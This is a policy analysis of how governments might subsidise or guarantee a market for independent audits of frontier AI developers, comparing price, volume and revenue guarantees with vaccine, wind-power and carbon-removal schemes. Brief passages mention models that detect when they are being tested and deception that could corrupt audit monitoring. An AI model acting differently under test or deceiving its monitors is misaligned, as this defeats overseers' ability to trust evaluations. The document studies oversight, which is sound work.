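# Public subsidies and guarantees for a market in independent AI audits

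## What an independent audit of a frontier AI model is, and who pays for one now

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the best performance of the day. In an independent, or third-party, audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks whether such a company's safety and security claims are true. It also checks whether the company's systems and practices comply with a law, an industry norm, or the company's own published safety policy. This definition follows *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and 46 colleagues.

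Several activities resemble an audit. Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. They know their models better than any outsider does, but they also decide when to release them, and readers of the card cannot tell whether a bad result was left out. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. An auditor may well run one, but the result does not show whether the company's safeguards work, whether it followed its release procedure, or how well it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any safeguards). Assurance is the broader business of measuring and vouching for AI systems, which includes auditing. A consultant who checks a bank's lending model for bias works in assurance but may never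 see a frontier developer's files.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the others. A developer runs many models, including unreleased research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly clear the main chatbot without examining a riskier system in the same company.

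### From contract to expiry

An audit starts with a contract that sets which risks and systems the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues propose covering misuse by criminals or states, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and harms from using the systems, such as emotional dependence. The contract also sets what the auditor may see, who may publish what, and the fee, which should not vary with the findings. The parties now negotiate each contract separately and keep most of the terms confidential.

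The auditor then needs access to the model. The minimum is "black-box" access, where the auditor sends inputs through a software interface and reads the outputs. Ideally the auditor can test several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, since the unfiltered version shows what would happen if the filters failed. Deeper access can include the model's internal workings, training records, incident reports and the minutes of release decisions. Developers fear leaks, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises or devices, under non-disclosure agreements. The non-profit OpenMined, together with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but so far only on small systems outside production.

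The auditor then tests the model with private sets of questions that probe for dangerous abilities, and specialists attack it in any way they can think of, which is known as red-teaming. The questions must stay private because they would become useless if a developer trained its next model on them. A newer difficulty is that some models can detect when they are being tested, so evaluators must now work out how those models would behave when they don't detect a test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The auditor also reads documents and interviews staff to find out whether practice matches the written policy.

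The company sees the draft report and may correct factual errors, and the auditor keeps a record of the company's objections. The final report states the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommended fixes. The board gets the full text, and the public gets a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

Keeping an audit accurate after it is finished is a running cost for the buyer, and this matters most for the economics. An audit's conclusion holds for a particular model version, safety configuration and way of deploying the model, and developers change all of these often. Brundage and colleagues say that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that a certificate should lapse or drop a level once one of its stated conditions no longer holds. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.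 Most outside assessments today are done only once, and developers frequently update systems without inviting the assessor back.

### Four levels of assurance

An outsider's confidence in an audit should depend on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues sort audits on that basis into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their estimates, including their January 2026 view of when each level would become feasible.

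| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access, some documents and interviews | Undisclosed systems, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already practicable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, sample logs, detailed safety documents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
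| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

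At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company's staff say. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor gathers evidence directly by repeating a sample of the company's own tests, checking that the model under examination is the one customers use, and asking staff how decisions get made in practice. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not lying. Only the two upper levels are designed to catch a company that is lying. AAL-4 is intended for uses like arms-control inspection, which could include agreements between the United States and China.

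They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is the only one of the four levels at which audits have been done. They count among the first examples a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. They also concede that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

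The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but the forecast depended on investment in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods, so the date alone does not show that anyone can routinely deliver such an audit in late 2026. In January the authors judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their forecast dates for both assumed large investments starting soon. They also attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. Several of them work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. The prices are best read as informed guesses from people close to the suppliers of audits.

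### The evaluators and their money

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls the third-party assessment ecosystem "relatively nascent" and sees few groups able to carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Taxpayers fund two of the important ones, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK institute said it had built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

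Reliable staff numbers for the private evaluators are hard to find. *AI safety sector faces severe talent shortage*, an unsigned summary page from 0dev, reports that METR had 35 staff, apparently in the summer of 2026, and struggled to recruit even at salaries of up to $503,000. This is weak evidence, but the order of magnitude is believable. If one of the best-known evaluators has a few dozen staff, a plausible guess is that the whole field has a few hundred full-time specialists.

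The newest institution in the field, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues for outside audits and works on standards for them, but does no audits itself. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, launched it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its backers include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, individual donors and the AI Underwriting Company, which expects audits to help it check whether clients meet its standards. Current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers have also donated.

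Philanthropy of this sort funds much of the rest of the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is the most systematic attempt to trace the field's funding.

 

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166, or a little over two per system card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards. Their money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps to assess its models. The paper covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Most of these evaluations also fall well short of an audit, so even two per card overstates the supply of audits.

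When the developer pays, it usually also chooses the evaluator and controls the evaluator's access. This conflict of interest is familiar in other industries, which have tried various remedies. The developer can also decline to take part. Axios reported that, as of July 2026, safety testing still depended on developers' voluntary cooperation.

### Britain's billion-pound assurance sector

Official British statistics seem to describe a far bigger business. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employ 12,572 people and generate £1.01 billion in gross value added, the value of what they produce minus the cost of the inputs they buy. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, mistakenly describes the £1.01 billion as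 revenue.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives 524 companies in the minister's foreword and 161 assurance firms in the introduction. The counts probably differ because only the second is limited to firms based in the UK. The roadmap describes the 524 as "operating in the market" and the 161 as "UK-based". If so, about 360 of the suppliers are foreign firms selling in Britain. The smaller count is unlikely to be the result of leaving out some types of firm, because DSIT divides the 524 into 84 specialised assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that assure AI they have adopted themselves, and no combination of those numbers adds up to 161.

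Neither count is a good guide to frontier audits. AI developers are the largest group among the 524, so the total includes many companies that check their own work or sell tools to others. Much of the trade is advice, training and help with internal procedures, and the specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. DSIT also leaves out non-profits, universities and research organisations because they do not sell commercial services, so it does not count organisations like METR. The UK government calls third-party firms a relatively small part of the market.

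The growth forecasts don't help either. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced the estimate, projects that the market will reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing at its recent rate. A year later, the roadmap put the market's potential for 2035 at over £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption come down. Both forecasts depend on how widely ordinary businesses use AI, and that could increase without any increase in the number of frontier developers.

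As a rough estimate, suppose that seven large developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) each bought two AAL-1 audits and one AAL-2 audit a year. At the estimated prices, with AAL-2 at its $1 million floor, they would spend between $11 million and $15 million worldwide, or about one per cent of the British sector's value added. An audit firm with AVERI's budget per employee, roughly $460,000 a year, could employ between 24 and 33 people on that income, about as many as METR. More frequent audits, or a move to AAL-3, would raise spending several times over, but only if developers wanted them or were required to buy them.

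Governments could try to create the missing demand for audits. Demand-side support is public money or promises that raise or secure auditors' fees, as opposed to grants for developing methods or training staff. It could take the form of guaranteed prices or revenue, long contracts, purchasing rules, or backing for insurers who ask for audits. No known government scheme guarantees prices or revenue for frontier audits, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries. The question is whether demand-side support can turn this small field, which now depends on grants, public budgets and developers' goodwill, into a market that pays for itself.

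## Why developers buy fewer audits than the public would want

Whether public money can start a lasting market for audits depends on why developers buy so few now. The private value of an audit is whatever the developer gains from extra sales, cheaper insurance and lower legal risk, minus the cost of letting auditors in. An audit that prevents a serious accident also protects many people who have never dealt with the developer. From the public's point of view, developers buy too few audits when an audit would be worth its price to society as a whole but not to the developer paying for it.

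### What the assurance trade reports

Most evidence on demand comes from AI assurance in general, where the typical customer uses AI rather than builds it. In March 2026 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* to explain why demand is weak. The coalition concluded that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value, and that existing demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. It expects demand to grow as assurers improve and businesses learn more about the risks of AI, and expects insurance to help only later.

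*Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt's post for the same coalition, gives four reasons why demand has stalled. Businesses do not know what regulators will expect of them, know little about what outside assurance offers, worry about exposing proprietary systems, and poorly understand the risks of new systems. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) cites another reason from the coalition's full report, that model developers already employ their own testers. Wahl works for Armilla, a company that sells AI insurance, took part in the workshop behind the report, and would gain from more assurance.

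In-house testing probably matters more for frontier developers than for anyone else, because they know their own models so well. But they lack credibility, and they will pay for it only if customers, insurers, courts or regulators ask for it.

At a March 2026 workshop in Glasgow run by the Partnership on AI with Britain's National Physical Laboratory, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Pratt attributes this largely to a lack of market incentives. When the organisers asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The attendees had chosen to come to a workshop on assurance. Some of them presumably sell it, and sellers in most trades think demand is too low. The poll is therefore poor evidence of what a frontier developer would pay, though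 it is a decent guide to what the field believes.

British providers had given regulators a similar account two years earlier. In interviews for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, many providers said that clients came to them mainly to protect their own reputations. They also noticed that foreign rules, such as the European Union's AI Act and a New York law on AI bias, were bringing in more work. Many wanted British regulators to press companies harder to take assurance seriously, which would also have brought the providers business.

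A developer that buys an audit to protect its reputation will want one that covers risks the public already worries about. DSIT found that the public worried about a limited range of harms, so businesses could not clearly tell from people's buying decisions which risks to reduce. A one-off certificate may also be enough to protect a developer's reputation. Assurers told the coalition that clients ask for monitoring after release less often than for any other service, even though audit findings quickly go out of date.

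DSIT has also estimated the missing demand for AI assurance in Britain, putting the gap between possible spending and the market's turnover at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The range is wide, and the estimate, like DSIT's other figures, is a poor guide to frontier audits.

### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

The most basic cause of weak demand is that much of the harm an audit could prevent would fall on outsiders. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat AI risk as a market failure and use a standard formula for how a company values a risky investment:

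RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the company's expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns could vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Every term refers to the company's own money, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues add that in periods of hype companies may underestimate the uncertainty, or their own dislike of it. They may then undervalue even the protection an audit gives their own profits.

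Suppose, for illustration, that an audit lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A developer that expects to bear 30% of the harm, through damages, fines and lost customers, gains $3 million from the audit. If it expects to bear only 15%, it gains $1.5 million, and outsiders get the other $8.5 million. In a catastrophe, the developer's share could be far smaller, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

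Extra sales could make up some of the difference. Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to win over cautious businesses and government agencies, and to help a developer defend itself in court. But customers would need to tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one, and most currently cannot. The UK government says that the quality of assurance services is unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation service issues them. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report in which more than 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could themselves lead to harm. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark. If customers give a developer as much credit for a $500,000 review as for a $3 million one,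 the developer has little reason to buy the expensive one.

Brundage and colleagues describe the result as adverse selection. Careful developers spend more on safety, but careless ones can make similar claims for less, and buyers who cannot tell them apart do not reward the care. Sellers can also reassure customers with indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses if something goes wrong. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI companies have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A customer with an indemnity has less reason to ask for an audit, even though the indemnity pays for harm rather than preventing it.

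Rivals also get some of the benefit. An auditor who works for several developers can compare them, spread good practices, and use lessons from the most advanced models to improve the safeguards on weaker ones. Brundage and colleagues count this as a strength of outside auditing, and it does benefit the public. But the developer that pays for the first audit of a new kind of risk covers the cost of inventing the method, and competitors can then buy a tested version for less, so every developer would rather go second. Auditors face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues want them to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it, which improves quality but also makes the work easier to copy. Frontier Economics listed such spillovers as one of four main barriers to the assurance market, along with unequal information, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failures.

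Developers have to weigh what they gain from an audit against the risks and delays of giving an auditor access. Besides fearing that secrets will leak, a company that does not know what information an auditor needs may fear handing over too much and weakening its own security, according to the UK government. Providers told the DRCF that some clients put delivery first, since a review can delay a launch. Providers have worked around these problems by placing their own staff in clients' teams, using remote access, and having clients write access rights into contracts with their AI suppliers. Even with these measures, a frontier developer that wants more assurance has to reveal more to its auditor. An auditor who can compare several developers also knows secrets from each of them.

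### Few buyers and a large bill in advance

An auditor has to spend heavily before it can sell anything. It must recruit specialists, write and validate private tests, and build secure ways to handle a developer's secrets. *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reports that public commenters saw incomplete standards and shortages of trained staff, data, computing power and funding as obstacles.

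The auditor also has to commit this money without knowing who will buy. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) described the global market as still open to any country because regulation, technical priorities and demand were all uncertain. Buyers can wait for the rules to become clear before they spend anything on assurance, and Wahl says that many are doing so. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, reports that providers have little incentive to offer a service if they are unsure that a project will survive its pilot stage. A small start-up may be unable to take the risk at all. This evidence comes from defence, policing and intelligence, where the state is the customer, but a private auditor waiting for a frontier developer to renew a contract faces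 much the same risk.

An auditor of frontier models has to recover nearly all its set-up costs from what DSIT calls the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI systems, whereas a supplier in most trades can recover them from hundreds of customers. The auditor's skills do not transfer easily to other work. Karner and colleagues' interviewees complained of a mismatch between assurance firms that focus on frontier AI and the wider range of systems that defence and security bodies need to check.

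Two conditions must hold for a market to exist. A developer buys an audit if its private value is at least the price. An auditor enters if the revenue it expects covers its fixed costs, which it pays however many audits it sells, as well as the running cost of each audit. If F is the set-up cost, c the running cost of one audit, n the number of audits sold each year and T the number of years over which the auditor recovers its set-up cost, the lowest price at which it breaks even is:

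p = c + F / (n × T)

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor spends $20 million to set up and recovers it over five years, ignoring interest. Each audit costs another $2 million to run, and each buyer takes one audit a year. At AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per employee per year, these amounts would pay for a little over 40 person-years of preparation and about four person-years of work on each audit.

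| Buyers a year | Audits in five years | Set-up cost per audit | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 3 | 15 | $1.33 million | $3.33 million |
| 4 | 20 | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 5 | 25 | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |
| 7 | 35 | $0.57 million | $2.57 million |

If the private value of an audit is $3 million, five buyers sustain the market because each pays only $2.8 million. With two buyers, the price would have to be $4 million, and neither would pay it. The market needs at least four buyers. The developers and the value they place on audits are the same in each case, so the outcome depends on how many buyers they expect. A developer will buy if it expects enough rivals to buy to bring the price down to an amount it is willing to pay. If it expects too few buyers, it holds back, which makes the shortage it expected more likely.

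The auditor must spend the $20 million before it knows how many buyers it will have. Suppose it charges the full $3 million and expects either five buyers or two. With five, it earns $1 million above running costs on each of 25 audits and ends up $5 million ahead. With two, it sells only ten audits and ends up $10 million behind. It therefore covers its costs on average only if the chance of five buyers is at least two in three. If investors also want a return of 10% a year and fees arrive at the end of each year, the break-even price even with five buyers is about $3.06 million, slightly more than the audit is worth to the buyer.

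An auditor that has already spent the $20 million to set up is still in a weak bargaining position. It does better to accept any fee above $2 million than to lose the job, and a large developer will know this. At a fee of $2.2 million, five buyers would cover only $5 million of the set-up cost in five years. An auditor that foresees this may never enter the market unless it can get its customers to sign long contracts first.

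The same arithmetic leaves little room for competition. Two auditors that shared five buyers equally would each need to charge $3.6 million. At a private value of $3 million, they would need eight buyers between them, more than the seven large developers counted earlier. If the example is roughly right, a market for the more expensive audits may have room for only one auditor at first. Developers would then be unable to play one auditor off against another, but they would also have no alternative if the auditor's work was poor.

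### When support can stop

If an audit is worth $1.5 million to the developer, no number of buyers can cover the auditor's costs, because each audit costs $2 million to run before counting set-up costs. Even if the state paid the whole $20 million set-up cost, the audits would continue only as long as a subsidy covered the remaining $500,000 for each one, or $2.5 million a year with five buyers.

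Temporary support can solve a problem of coordination or learning, but it cannot close a lasting gap between private and public benefit. If an audit is worth $3 million to a developer, the difficulty is getting enough buyers and an auditor to commit at the same time. A government guarantee could do that, and the market could continue without it once five developers were buying every year. If an audit is worth only $1.5 million to a developer, it may still be well worth having for the public. In the accident example, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm at a cost of $2.8 million, so a subsidy could be good value for taxpayers. The subsidy would have to be permanent, however, unless the government raised the audit's private value, for instance through legal liability or an audit requirement.

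Learning can move a market from one position to the other, though perhaps not far enough. Audits may get cheaper as auditors gain experience and automate their tests. With five buyers and a private value of $1.5 million, the running cost of an audit would have to fall from $2 million to $700,000 before the market could support itself. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some costs but say others will always remain. Learning can also raise the private value if developers discover that auditors find faults their own staff missed, or if customers begin to ask for audits.

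Temporary help can address some causes of weak demand better than others. Ignorance of what assurance offers should fade with experience, as should auditors' doubts about whether anyone will buy it. Customers may learn to recognise a good audit once there are standards and accredited auditors, and safer methods of access can reduce the fear of leaks. But a developer can understand the harm to outsiders and still have no financial reason to prevent it, and rivals will continue to benefit from its audits after the help ends.

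A government would find it hard to tell which kind of problem it was paying to solve. While a subsidy runs, five developers may each buy an audit every year whether it is worth $3 million or $1.5 million to them. Asking them would not help much, since a developer that hopes for a larger subsidy has a reason to understate what audits are worth to it.

An auditor's methods will also probably go out of date in less than five years. Developers release more capable models every few months, so tests become too easy or fail to cover a new kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that conventional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. Many assurers have not yet settled on methods. One specialist told ICAEW that more of them were probably still working out what to do than doing it.

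Secure premises and trained staff outlast a set of test questions, so suppose that half of the auditor's $20 million investment lasts five years and the other half only two. Renewal then costs $7 million a year, and the break-even price with five buyers is $3.4 million. At a private value of $3 million, a market that seemed to need public support only once would need it again every few years. If the auditor had to repeat the whole investment every two years, the break-even price would rise to $4 million, the same as with two buyers and methods that last for five years.

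Private values between $2 million and $2.8 million are the easiest to misjudge. At $2.5 million, each audit more than covers its running cost, so an auditor whose set-up the state had paid for would look profitable. But after five years with five buyers, it would have saved only $12.5 million towards the next $20 million set-up cost, and would need the state to cover the remaining $7.5 million.

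## Price, volume and revenue guarantees for auditors

The auditor in the example has to spend $20 million before it knows whether two developers or five will buy its audits. A government could take on part of that risk by promising money in advance, in one of three ways. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to pay a set price for units that meet a stated standard. A contract for difference pays a seller the difference when the market price is below an agreed price, and usually requires the seller to pay back the difference when it is above. A revenue guarantee makes up the shortfall if a seller sells too few units to cover its fixed costs.

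The evidence on them comes from vaccines, renewable power and carbon removal, where sellers also have to spend heavily before they can sell anything.

### How the vaccine commitment worked

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and vaccines against those common in poor countries were in late trials, according to Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). The three economists helped design the scheme that followed.

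They explain the need for it as a hold-up problem, which an auditor also faces once it has spent its $20 million. After a manufacturer builds a factory, buyers can push the price down towards the running cost, so a manufacturer that foresees this builds too small a factory, or none. A donor can reduce this risk by promising a higher price before the manufacturer builds.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder showed in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022) that the right guarantee depends on how developed the product is. A guarantee for a product that does not exist yet needs to encourage research, while one for a product close to market mainly needs to secure enough production capacity. A flat bonus per dose is a poor way to secure capacity, because a monopolist with a small factory can still collect the whole fund over a longer period. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend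 tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it commits to provide.

The scheme began in 2009 under Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, which the World Bank held. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, invited manufacturers to offer a number of doses a year, and an independent committee checked each vaccine against technical requirements. A manufacturer whose vaccine passed had to supply its doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi paid that price, with the receiving country contributing part of it.

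In return, the manufacturer received a share of the fund equal to its share of the annual target of 200 million doses. In Gavi's example, a company that offers 50 million doses a year earns a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It receives the money as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its doses. Over ten years, it supplies 500 million doses at an average price of $4.25.

The scheme guaranteed a price but very little volume. Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, a record of the contracts, lists firm purchase commitments of only 20%, 15% and 10% for the first three years of each contract. If those are shares of a year's doses, they add up to less than 5% of a ten-year contract. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40, and to $3.30 from 2014. In exchange, Gavi guaranteed to pay the basic price on 80% of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015. Pfizer seems to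 have thought that more certainty about volume was worth about 6% of its price, though this was only one deal.

### Did the commitment cause the supply?

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and manufacturers were supplying over 160 million doses a year, enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate of 700,000 lives saved, and put the cost at $83 for each year of healthy life saved. These figures show that the vaccine was a bargain, but not how much the commitment contributed. The economists admit that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price.

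Their best evidence is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an advance market commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the comparison uses only one other vaccine, and other things differed too. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found faster uptake than for comparable vaccines, but attributed this partly to other programmes and to a strong WHO recommendation that came before the commitment.

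Critics worried before the scheme began that it would overpay companies. Light's *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (2005) objected to an earlier proposal that would have promised companies revenues like those from a major Western drug. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that much of what critics feared did happen. A vaccine had been on the market since 2000, so there was little research to speed up. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money, and the designers set the price without adequate data on manufacturing costs. The two companies expanded only as far as their contracts required. Between 2012 and 2014, shortages reached 29 million doses and delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

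Kremer and colleagues reply that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were worse. They also argue that the price had to match the lowest offer a company would accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. A company may refuse a lower offer, and the harm to children would then far outweigh the saving. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. They concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have taken less. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India, a late entrant, agreed to supply its vaccine for $2.

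Gavi's final evaluation supports MSF on research and Kremer and colleagues on supply. The evaluators interviewed 71 experts and compared uptake with that of three other vaccines. They found little price competition and no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research, but concluded that the commitment had raised production by making manufacturers more confident of demand. MSF considers the forecasts too low, while the evaluators call them "structurally optimistic". Both may be right about different years, since India, by far the most populous eligible country, did not adopt the vaccine until 2017, and then only in some states.

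The commitment probably sped up the growth of capacity for vaccines that already worked or nearly did. That is some reason to use the same kind of commitment for AAL-1 audits, which auditors already know how to do, and perhaps for AAL-2. It is a much weaker reason to use one for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because many of the methods those audits need don't exist yet.

### Contracts for difference in British renewable power

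A British wind farm can nearly always find a buyer for its electricity, but the price may collapse after the owner has borrowed billions to build it. Since 2014 the government has dealt with this by offering generators a contract for difference. The payment is:

payment = (strike price − reference price) × quantity

The strike price is the price agreed in the contract, and the reference price is a measure of the wholesale price. If the strike price is £80 per megawatt-hour, the reference price is £60, and the wind farm produces 1,000 megawatt-hours, it receives £20,000 on top of what it earns in the market. If the reference price rises to £100, the wind farm pays back £20,000.

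The government-owned Low Carbon Contracts Company signs the contracts, which last 15 or 20 years, and a levy on electricity suppliers pays for them. Generators compete for the contracts in auctions, where the lowest bids win until the budget runs out, and the government sets a maximum price for each technology. Quality is hardly an issue, because megawatt-hours are interchangeable and a meter records the quantity.

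The cost of British offshore wind fell steeply between 2015 and 2022. Grillo and de Leon, in *Can Contracts for Difference be the 'superhero' of durable CDR?*, attribute much of the industry's growth to contracts for difference. They cite Dogger Bank, a £9 billion project that won its contract in 2019 and began generating in 2023. Larger turbines and low interest rates also helped in those years.

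The Subsidy Advice Unit (2026), the part of Britain's competition authority that reviews large subsidies, found good qualitative evidence that some projects would not be viable without support, but noted that the government had not fully modelled what would happen if the support stopped. The eighth round of contracts opened in July 2026, twelve years after the scheme began. The government estimates that seventh-round contracts will cost £40 billion over their lifetimes, but *Contracts for Difference (CfD) Allocation Round 7* (2026), the official note on that estimate, warns that the figure is highly uncertain because it depends on future electricity prices and the weather.

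The government has also had to close loopholes. New measures aim to stop generators from delaying the start of a contract while market prices are high. Another rule, now permanent, bars them from giving up a contract and bidding the same capacity again in hope of a better price.

### Carbon removal and the problem of checking quality

Carbon removal companies take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, for instance by filtering air with machines, turning plant waste into charcoal or spreading crushed rock on fields. Customers cannot see the tonnes they have paid for, so they have to rely on measurements, models and somebody's assurance that the carbon will stay stored.

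Some companies, including Stripe and McKinsey, have set up their own advance market commitment for carbon removal. Grillo and de Leon think the industry also needs contracts for difference. They describe a market similar to the one for audits, with mostly voluntary buyers, separately negotiated deals and unclear prices, and lenders will not finance a carbon removal plant on that basis.

Under their plan, sellers would bid for government contracts and would have to meet quality standards from private registries or the European Union. The reference price would come from emissions trading systems, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. They admit that few of those systems have prices high enough to support long-lasting carbon removal. Both work in the industry, and they base their argument on the success of wind power rather than on results in carbon removal.

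Governments would face similar problems in supporting clean steel and other industrial products. *Contracts for Difference to Spur Clean and Competitive Industry* (2025), by the American energy-efficiency organisation ACEEE, lists decisions that a government must make before signing a contract. The government must choose a suitable market price for comparison, decide whether outsiders will verify the emissions, and decide whether to count emissions from the product alone or from its whole life cycle. These rules can affect whether a seller qualifies.

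An auction makes weak checks more dangerous. If the lowest bid wins and the standard accepts optimistic measurements, a company that measures carelessly can underbid one that measures well. The problem is worse for audits, because a carbon buyer can pay for a second measurement, but a government that has supported an audit with no adverse findings cannot easily tell whether the auditor missed something.

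### What each instrument would pay an auditor

Suppose a government made an advance market commitment of $20 million for audits at a stated assurance level. It would pay the auditor $2 million on top of the developer's fee for each of the first ten audits that met the standard. In return, the auditor would commit to being able to do five audits a year and charge developers no more than the running cost of $2 million per audit. At five audits a year, the auditor would recover its $20 million set-up cost in two years, and at two audits a year, in five years. If nobody bought an audit, the auditor would receive nothing and lose the set-up cost.

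The low fee would attract developers that value an audit at between $2 million and $2.8 million and would not pay the full cost. But a permanent cap near the running cost would leave an auditor unable to renew its methods. An auditor has to keep replacing its tests, whereas a vaccine factory can keep producing after the bonus runs out. If half of the auditor's investment lasts only two years, as in the earlier example, it needs $3.4 million from each of five buyers.

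The standard would also be harder to write than the one for vaccines. A company with dozens of models is harder to audit than a company with one main model, so a fixed bonus would tempt auditors to choose the easier job. The government could set bonuses by assurance level and developer size, and require a minimum level of access and staff time. Even then, a developer may prefer an audit that finds little, while a country that helps pay for a vaccine wants one that works.

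A contract for difference would run into trouble sooner, because audits have no public market price, only a fee that the developer and auditor agree on, usually in confidence. If the government promised to top up every fee to $2.8 million, the developer could offer one dollar and the auditor would lose nothing by accepting. A wind farm can't push the price down this way, because it doesn't set the wholesale price of electricity on its own.

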